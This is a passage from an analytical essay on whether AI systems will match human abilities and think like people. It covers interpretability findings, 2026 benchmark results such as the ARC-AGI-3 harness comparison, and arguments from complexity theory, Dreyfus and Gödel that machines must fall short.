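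Later work disputes how much the correction removes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also agree on a network of links that joins the whole collection, though they agree less on exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) find in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this result mostly repeats the agreement about neighbours, because about 88% of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbour.

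Shi and colleagues also find that the correction can hide a trend. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which can be higher by chance in larger models. In one family of language models, correcting for this turned a strong positive trend (0.68) into a strong negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend stayed positive. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question, while agreement about neighbours is fairly well established.

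Even if all models came to represent the world in the same way, that would not show that they resemble people. They might share a representation that suits computers, or they might agree because they learned from the same human photographs and text.

Two systems can also share a representation but use different procedures. Suppose a schoolchild and Claude each do every sum from 1 + 1 to 99 + 99. Both might represent 95 as close to 94 and far from 12. Comparing only their representations of the answers would then show a perfect match, even though the child carried the 1 and Claude combined a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit. Most of the evidence for convergence concerns representations, while much of the evidence for divergence concerns what a system does with them, so both claims can be true.

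### Predicting people's choices

Matching human behaviour is another possible sign of a human-like process. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues describe Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that they trained on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models in nearly every experiment, and it still did well when the researchers changed the story in which a task was set.

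Critics soon found Centaur behaving in ways no person would. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always pick a particular option, and Centaur mostly kept choosing what people had chosen in the original task. Apparently it had learned which answers people tend to give and did not need to understand the question.

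These replies don't make Centaur's predictions any less accurate, but Centaur can predict people's choices without deciding as they do. If it decided as people do, it should also have the same limits, and in the digit test it doesn't.

Memory limits also account for some of the differences between language models and people that Lappin (2026) describes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, a review of research on language and reasoning. In one experiment, a model called Chinchilla matched verbs to their subjects in complicated nested sentences more reliably than people did. The model did better because it can look back at every earlier word, while people lose track of the subject as words pile up between it and the verb.

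The advantage can also make models respond to things that people ignore. In another experiment, people and models saw a picture and then rated how natural a sentence sounded. An earlier study found that a preceding passage of text pushes people's ratings towards the middle of the scale. A picture had almost no such effect on people, but it did affect the models. Lappin suggests that people filter out the picture, while models keep it as part of the context.

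Lappin also concludes that language models rely mainly on recognising patterns and reason poorly about unfamiliar problems. This part of the review is dated, because much of its evidence comes from models such as BERT (2018) and GPT-4o (2024), while systems of 2026 have solved open problems in mathematics. The newer systems may still reason differently from people, but weak results from older models don't show that they do.

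The difference in learning is easier to measure. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on small amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, more than 100,000 times as much. Training also uses far more energy. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours in 32 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 used about 1,300 megawatt-hours, over 200 times as much.

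Neither comparison is quite fair, because the child also learns from sight, touch and conversation, while Llama learns several languages, computer programming and more facts than anyone could remember. Evolution gives the child a head start, which complicates both comparisons, as it did Cotra's lifetime anchor. A different way of learning also doesn't necessarily lead to a different way of reasoning.

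### A shared workspace

The most striking resemblance so far is in how a model organises its processing. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, specialised processes that people aren't aware of do most of the brain's work. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many processes can read it, and people can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

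In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by looking for information that Claude could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal numbers would alter the final layer, from which it picks its words, both at that moment and later in the text. Averaged over a thousand prompts, this is

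J = average of (change in final layer) / (change in this layer)

The average separates what Claude is generally ready to talk about from what it happens to mention in one text. It gives a direction in Claude's internal space for each word in Claude's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the small combinations of these directions the "J-space".

The J-space does much more than supply words. While Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21, 42 and 49 appeared there in turn. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then named the language as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but it continued the passage in good Spanish. Anthropic reports that when the researchers blocked the J-space altogether, Claude still held normal conversations but lost its "higher-order cognitive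 functions".

People have a similar division between deliberate thought and automatic skill. It may also explain Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59, since people who add 4 and 17 also know they got 21 but usually can't say how. Nobody built this division into Claude, so brains and language models may both have developed it because it is useful for flexible reasoning.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired the work. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find many parallels with the human workspace and several differences. In brains, loops of activity keep information in the workspace, whereas activity in Claude passes through the layers once for each word. Claude can consult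 any earlier part of a conversation with equal ease, but the conversation leaves no lasting trace in its connections. Its J-space seems to hold about six distinct ideas at a time, slightly more than the three or four that people can usually keep in mind.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that some of Claude's representations are available for both reasoning and speech, but want more evidence that these form a single system. The method is designed to find representations with broad effects on what Claude says later, so it isn't surprising that those it finds are unusually influential. Another commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a different model, so those results don't rest only on Anthropic's study of its own product.

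The finding doesn't show that Claude experiences anything. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, or experience. Gurnee and colleagues studied access consciousness and take no position on how it relates to experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think a full explanation of access would leave nothing further to explain, so on their view the finding is evidence of some degree of consciousness. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether language models have phenomenal consciousness.

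### Concepts that people lack

Researchers usually look inside models for concepts they already have, such as Texas or deception, which biases the search towards human-like results. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose looking for the others. They separate four ways in which an artificial mind might be alien:

- It may have abilities far beyond ours, or a very different mix of them.
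- It may have goals that differ from ours but that we can describe.
- It may have ideas that people would be unlikely to think of but can understand, like the AlphaZero chess plans that grandmasters partly learned.
- It may use concepts that people have no adequate way to express.

The last kind would involve the most alien process. Researchers might find such a concept, measure when it is active and see what happens when they remove it, but still not be able to say what it means.

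Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that such concepts could exist. Every description in a human language is a finite string of symbols, so all the descriptions could be put in one numbered list. An idealised system whose state varies continuously has too many possible properties for such a list, so some of them have no description. The same is true of the mercury in a thermometer, so a system can have indescribable properties without having concepts. Pierucci and colleagues say that whether a model uses any of these properties is a question for experiment.

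The prompts that Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain may involve such concepts, or they may involve ordinary ones that the method misses. Until researchers can tell these two cases apart, evidence of human concepts in a model shows that part of its process is familiar, but not how large that part is.

### Copying a brain

One route, whole brain emulation, would produce a human-like process by design. It means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 roadmap, divide the work into three parts: scanning a brain finely enough to see its connections, turning the scan into a model of how each neuron responds to the others, and running the model on a computer, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

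Scanning has advanced a long way but has much further to go.

| Year published | What researchers mapped | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Nervous system of a roundworm | 302 |
| 2023 | Brain of a fruit fly larva | About 3,000 |
| 2024 | Brain of an adult fruit fly | About 139,000 |
| 2025 | A cubic millimetre of mouse brain | Tens of thousands |
| Not yet done | A human brain | About 86 billion |

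The largest complete wiring map grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm's and the adult fly's, doubling every 4.3 years on average. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, or 19 more doublings. At the same pace, researchers would finish mapping one around 2107. This estimate is very rough, since it rests on two data points and most of the growth came in the last few years, as software took over tracing neurons.

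Scientists have had the worm's wiring map for four decades but still can't emulate everything the worm does, partly because the map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the brain change it. Work on the fly is more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring and correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. For the 2025 mouse map, unlike the earlier ones, researchers first recorded the activity of many of the neurons in the living animal.

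Computing power may be a smaller obstacle, but imitating each neuron closely enough to preserve a person's memories and habits could take far more of it than Carlsmith estimates is needed to match the brain's abilities.

Neuroscientists mostly expect emulation of a human brain to come after 2100, if it comes at all. *What are memories made of?* (Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories and when emulation might be possible. Their median estimates were 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

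Capable AI could bring those dates forward by tracing neurons and designing experiments faster than people can. But then AI systems that are not emulations would already be doing expert neuroscientists' work before anyone ran the first emulation of a human brain.

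## The uneven abilities of the strongest systems

A system's strengths and weaknesses are easier to study than how it produces its results, because anyone can give it a task and see how well it does. In late 2026, the strongest models outperform nearly all experts at some kinds of work but are still too unreliable for much of what an ordinary employee does.

The strengths are clearest in mathematics and computer security. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. The test's research-level problems could take a specialist weeks. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on software, and that during testing it found and used two previously unknown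 flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a related model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

A percentage alone doesn't show whether a system is better or worse than people, though. The programmer Simon Willison lists Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench beside a score of 42.4% on another security test, ExploitGym. The lower score may reflect a weakness in Astra, or ExploitGym may be a harder test. Most people would score zero on both. A proper profile of a system's abilities needs a human score for every test, and many tests don't have one.

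Office work is a fairer comparison because ordinary people do it. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% on AutomationBench, according to company figures collected in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

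The strongest models are also inconsistent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. The model's accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be anything from 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, to 92.5%, if it fails each of them only once in five attempts. If it always fails the same questions, an employer could learn not to give it those, but if it fails them only occasionally, somebody would have to check every answer.

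Factual recall has a similar problem. The best score on a test that penalises made-up answers was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Naam found that AI's reliable time horizon on real work at OpenAI and Google was only minutes. Errors like these may be part of the reason, because they matter more in long projects.

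People probably keep their largest lead in physical work. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive, but engineers design factories to be predictable. A robot that completed each step 96% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish a 20-step job only 44% of the time. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a harder test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Most adults could do this after some searching.

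People also get better at a job by doing it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories, because using the model doesn't change it. A product can save notes from one conversation for use in the next, but the model doesn't learn from them the way a person learns from experience.

### One model, two scores

During 2026, however, the strongest models improved enormously at learning within a single task. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation. A system plays simple turn-based games that it has never seen, without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan how to win.

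The score depends on how many moves the system needs as well as on whether it wins. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The maximum score is 100%. Thinking doesn't count as a move, but a system that takes 100 moves where the human standard is 10 scores 1%, so trying everything until something works scores almost nothing.

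Many people fall short of the human standard, whether it is the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder described it in March, or the median player who finished the level, as in ARC Prize's September account. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who took 44% more moves than the standard on every level would get about the same score.

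On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model. It sets which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains.

ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes down and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the record of the earlier part of a long game. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

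| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters, because Astra scored above 96% at every setting with the adapter. With the Standard harness, effort matters a lot, probably because Astra has to work the game out again from its notes at every move. Oddly, it does better there with no reasoning than with a little. One guess is that a model that reasons privately leaves some of its best ideas out of its notes and then loses them.

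Which score is more informative depends on the question. ARC Prize compares models using the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal setup, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends this as the way to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI objects that the setup removes something its models have in both training and ordinary use. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history of its older GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

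The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter also isn't designed for particular games. With a harness that researchers built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

Even 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though the two figures come from different sets of games. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few moves even after machines began to win the games.

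Astra's 99.9% run, however, cost about $18,800. That is at least $139 a game, since the run used only some of the benchmark's 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $18 a game, including the bonus for finishing. Astra had therefore not yet matched people at these games by the standard of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

A late-November copy of ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These are probably scores with the adapter, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%. In March, every leading model had scored below 1%. Less powerful models are still very uneven, even within ARC Prize's tests. Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, in which the puzzles don't move, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

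ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A new employee also has to find out whom to ask and which official rules people actually follow.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that we should expect such uneven profiles. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments.

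There are countless possible goals and environments, with no correct way to list or weigh them. Someone could choose a list and weights and calculate that a system's intelligence is 3.56, but an equally sensible list could give a very different number.

Published rankings have this problem on a smaller scale. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 65 to 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). But by OpenAI's figures, Astra is 5.5 points ahead on Agents' Last Exam and passes more than twice as many assignments in a test of legal work, so a law firm could reasonably call Astra the more intelligent of the two.

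IQ tests don't provide the missing scale. People who do well on them may tend to be good at other things, but that would be a fact about humans and needn't hold for machines. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this plainly doesn't establish human-level intelligence. They conclude that human intelligence is one of a great many patterns of strengths and weaknesses, and that a machine needn't develop a similar pattern before becoming more capable than we are.

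Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude by predicting that machines will be strange intelligences, with strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, because they have a different architecture from brains, no evolutionary history and no bodily needs. On this view, a single silly mistake proves little. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle and still classify most pictures better than people do. People fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes would look just as silly to anything immune to them.

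The prediction is the weakest part of the argument. The fact that many patterns are possible doesn't mean a machine's pattern will probably be unlike ours. Many languages are possible too, but a model trained on English text writes English, because training doesn't pick from the possibilities at random. How likely a machine's pattern is to differ from ours depends on what selects it. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different process, but a different process can still produce the same abilities. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 using a method that schools don't teach, and still gets the correct answer, 95.

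Existing systems are better evidence. Developers have trained them on an immense amount of human writing, yet they still have a strange mix of strengths and weaknesses, as do the Go programs that lose to an amateur's trick. The best guess is that AI systems will keep having such a mix for the next few years. Today's systems are a much weaker guide to 2100, because developers will have had decades to remove the weaknesses.

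The lack of a single scale is also only a limited problem for the claim that AI will match and exceed human skills. The weight given to each task affects the overall comparison only while machines are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If machines were better at every human task, they would rank higher under any weighting. "Better at everything people do" is therefore a clearer milestone than "human-level overall".

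### Whether one machine could do everything

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar case in his 2017 Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He compared the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, so there is no sensible way to arrange squirrels, dolphins, parrots and people in a line.

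Kelly went further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel, predicting that no single machine will outperform us at everything we do. He argued that engineers can't optimise every feature of a design at once, so a general-purpose mind will always perform worse than specialised ones. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a group outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

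The trade-off between generality and specialised skill is real, but a general machine can surpass people even if specialised machines beat it at every task. It can also make specialised tools for itself. When ARC Prize let Astra write code while playing a maze game, Astra built one program for finding the way, another for combat and a third for predicting how the patrols would move.

Kelly's point about machines as a group also fits the first claim better than he may have intended. HLMI requires that machines can do every task, but not that a single machine can do them all. A thousand specialised systems would satisfy it if some of them could also coordinate the work.

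*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, recommends aiming for specialised systems. It argues that even people don't have general intelligence. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he and everyone else are bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. We don't notice how narrow our abilities are because we rarely attempt things no human can do.

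Goldfeder and his colleagues would replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything important they do and can learn useful things that people can't do. The natural measure is how fast it learns a new task, so a machine that couldn't yet lay bricks would still qualify if it could quickly learn to lay them better than a bricklayer. ARC-AGI-3 measures a small part of this by counting the moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game.

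Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis object that human brains are general because, with enough time, memory and data, they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and his colleagues reply that real people have very little of any of these. Both sides may be right, since a brain could in principle learn things that no one has the time, memory or data to learn in a lifetime.

Their case for specialisation relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But nearly all of those problems have no pattern to learn, while the jobs people do are a tiny and closely related group, so the theorem doesn't prevent one system from being good at all of them. Cost is a more convincing reason to specialise, because a firm that only needs its invoices processed won't want to pay for a system that can also prove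 theorems.

### Are the gaps closing?

There is a simple argument that machines will eventually be able to do everything people can. Models are trained on what people have written, and developers sell them to do people's jobs. If a firm still has to hire a person for some task, developers have a reason to make their models better at it.

Some of the newest training follows this pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes training Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. On the company's own test of long professional projects, the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than the September version. Scores on several other tests have risen too.

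| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Below 1%, March 2026 | 100%, November 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra |
| AutomationBench (automating a workflow) | 41.4%, September 2026 | 53.9%, November 2026 |
| *A Definition of AGI* (human cognitive abilities) | 27%, GPT-4 in 2023 | 57%, GPT-5 in 2025 |

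The ARC-AGI-3 row somewhat overstates the progress because the harness changed along with the models. Most of the figures for the two office tests come from the companies that sell the models.

*A Definition of AGI* is the most useful of these for finding gaps because it is based on human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people into ten groups, such as mathematics, vision, and reading and writing, and give each group 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult.

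GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, which had come out 29 months earlier. The total rose because models improved at tasks they could already do to some extent. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. At the same rate of improvement, a model would reach 100% in early 2029, but the rise in the total doesn't indicate when models will begin to store long-term memories.

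The total also depends on adding the ten scores, which lets nine strengths compensate for one severe weakness. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the scores, GPT-5 would have got zero overall. A person who could form no new memories would struggle to keep most jobs, so multiplying isn't obviously a worse choice. The effect of this choice on the total illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about scales.

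GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models would do better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The results are less encouraging about memory, since changing the software around Astra alone raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The adapter's memory also lasts only for the game, whereas an experienced nurse draws on what she learned from patients ten years ago.

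In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a reason to expect some gaps to last. Present training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that aren't, such as calming a frightened patient. A company's priorities also affect which abilities improve. Pachocki thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but says the company has chosen to concentrate on automating AI research and alignment (making AI systems try to do the right thing by human standards).

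Even if developers removed every weakness, the resulting system wouldn't have a human ability profile, because it would keep its strengths. It would do everything at least as well as a person and some things thousands of times faster. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, points out that developers would have to dumb down today's chatbots before they could pass for a normal human across the board. So if machines do come to cover all human abilities, the first claim would be true, and the second would still largely hold in the ability-profile sense, because the machines' abilities would be far more uneven than any person's.

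### Most things before everything

Pachocki writes that AI doesn't need to match or exceed every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, because "it just needs to surpass enough of them". *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, adds that AI doesn't have to be better at everything to make itself better at everything. These are good reasons not to take comfort in a chatbot's mistakes, but they don't establish that machines will match all human skills. Someone could accept both points and still expect plumbing to need people in 2100.

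The chance that AI will match every human skill depends on how closely the skills are connected. Suppose all human work came down to 20 skills, and machines had a 95% chance of matching each one by 2100. The chance of matching all 20 would be only 36% if the skills were independent, but 95% if a single breakthrough would deliver all or none of them. Automated AI research would connect the skills, because the same artificial researchers could work on each in turn. Skills that depend on slow experiments or expensive equipment would be less connected to the rest.

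Physical skills are the most likely to come last. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 most often named jobs in computing and mathematics instead, but machines have since advanced fastest in those fields. Goldfeder and his colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines have difficulty with things people find easy, such as walking, but easily do some things people find hard, such as playing chess. Movement and vision evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we don't notice how difficult they are.

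Training data may widen the difference. The internet contains many proofs and programs, but few descriptions of how firmly to hold an egg. A robot can practise in a simulation, which helps only as far as the simulation behaves like a real kitchen, or with real eggs, which is slow. Kelly calls overlooking this sort of delay "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without experiments in the world. Manufacturers also have to make robot hands that are as sensitive and durable as human hands and cost less than hiring a person.

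None of this looks impossible by 2100. The human hand shows that a physical object can do this kind of work, and engineers have 74 years to develop robots that can work in unfamiliar kitchens as well as car factories. But the LEAP panel's milestone leaves out physical work, so machines could reach it while still being bad at plumbing. Anyone who gives the LEAP milestone an 80% chance by 2100 should give HLMI a somewhat lower chance, and how much lower should depend mainly on how capable they expect robots to become.

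## Arguments that machines must fall short, or need a mind like ours

Slow progress in robotics might delay a machine that can do everything people do, but some critics think such a machine can never be built. They argue that learning human abilities from data takes too much computation, or that human skill depends on a body, on mathematical insight no program can have, or on processes too complex to model. Other critics concede that a machine might perform perfectly, but deny that it would understand or feel anything. The first group's arguments, if correct, would make the forecast false, but the second group's would support the part of it that says AI will lack a human-like mind.

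### An attempted proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most precise argument against human-level machines. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist in principle. But they argue that nobody can find one by training a machine on examples, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

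They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, and can collect flawless examples of what people do in different situations. The task is to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described by n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If people might respond in 10 of 1,000 possible ways, a program that picks at random will do something human-like 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by only ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n², or one in a million for situations 1,000 digits long. Ingenia also needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

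Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Their proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which is true.

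A fast learning method would solve this puzzle as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method on a sample.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

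But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Such methods could be used to break state-of-the-art encryption and automate the proofs of theorems (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, Ingenia's fast learning method can't exist either.

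Faster computers help little with problems like this. If the work doubles with each extra digit, for example, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more digits in the same time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

### Human behaviour has structure

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof covers the wrong examples, because it allows the situations and behaviours to follow any pattern a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns as hard to predict as the output of a secret code. Human behaviour is much more regular. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow grammatical rules.

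Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would apply if the examples were labeled photographs. It would then imply that machines can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but they learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

The proof shows that learning is hard in the worst case, but some cases may still be easy. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes, as another example, that deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can correctly classify a given set of examples is among the hardest problems in NP, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests that AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits people would expect if every NP problem were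 easy, while encryption remains unbroken.

A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out complicated algorithms, including some whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people do long calculations on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. A learner will fail if the data leave out something essential, such as the key to a code, but that isn't an interesting limit on intelligence. He argues that an impossibility proof would need a precise definition of human behaviour and would have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit that behaviour. He doesn't claim that human-level AI is achievable.

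Guerzhoy's objection defeats the theorem as a proof about people. Existing systems also count against its practical conclusion, since language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, and Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in psychology experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that success in simpler situations doesn't refute a theorem about what happens as situations become more complex, but the theorem doesn't show that real situations are complex enough for the difficulty to matter. They also expected rigorous tests to keep exposing unhuman behaviour, and this prediction has held up better. Centaur, for example, recalled 256 digits in one such test.

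Even a sound version of the theorem wouldn't rule out superhuman skill that isn't human-like. Under the theorem, a program succeeds only by behaving as people might, so a move no human would play counts as a failure, however strong it is. AlphaZero became superhuman without training on human games. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that learning from human data doesn't limit a system to human ability. Someone could restate the theorem with "competent" in place of "human-like", but Guerzhoy's objection would still apply.

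In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues from the fact that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them were computationally intractable, then either the supposedly hard NP problems would be easy, or we would be the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the broad claim that no feasible process can produce a human-level mind, but it doesn't answer the theorem directly, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour.

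### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. An experienced driver sees when to brake without consulting a rule about distances. Dreyfus thought people can do this because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which determine which features of a situation matter. A program would need an endless list of facts, and then more rules to decide which facts were relevant.

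He was largely right about the rule-based programs of his time. The best reply is that neural networks also learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. He discussed a difficulty raised by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who claimed in 1960 that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen". Language models now handle such sentences easily.

Dreyfus later doubted that neural networks would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs. This doubt has held up better, since Go programs still make mistakes no professional would, and robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens. But a machine can do a job well even if it generalises differently from people.

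### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that minds aren't machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument has four steps.

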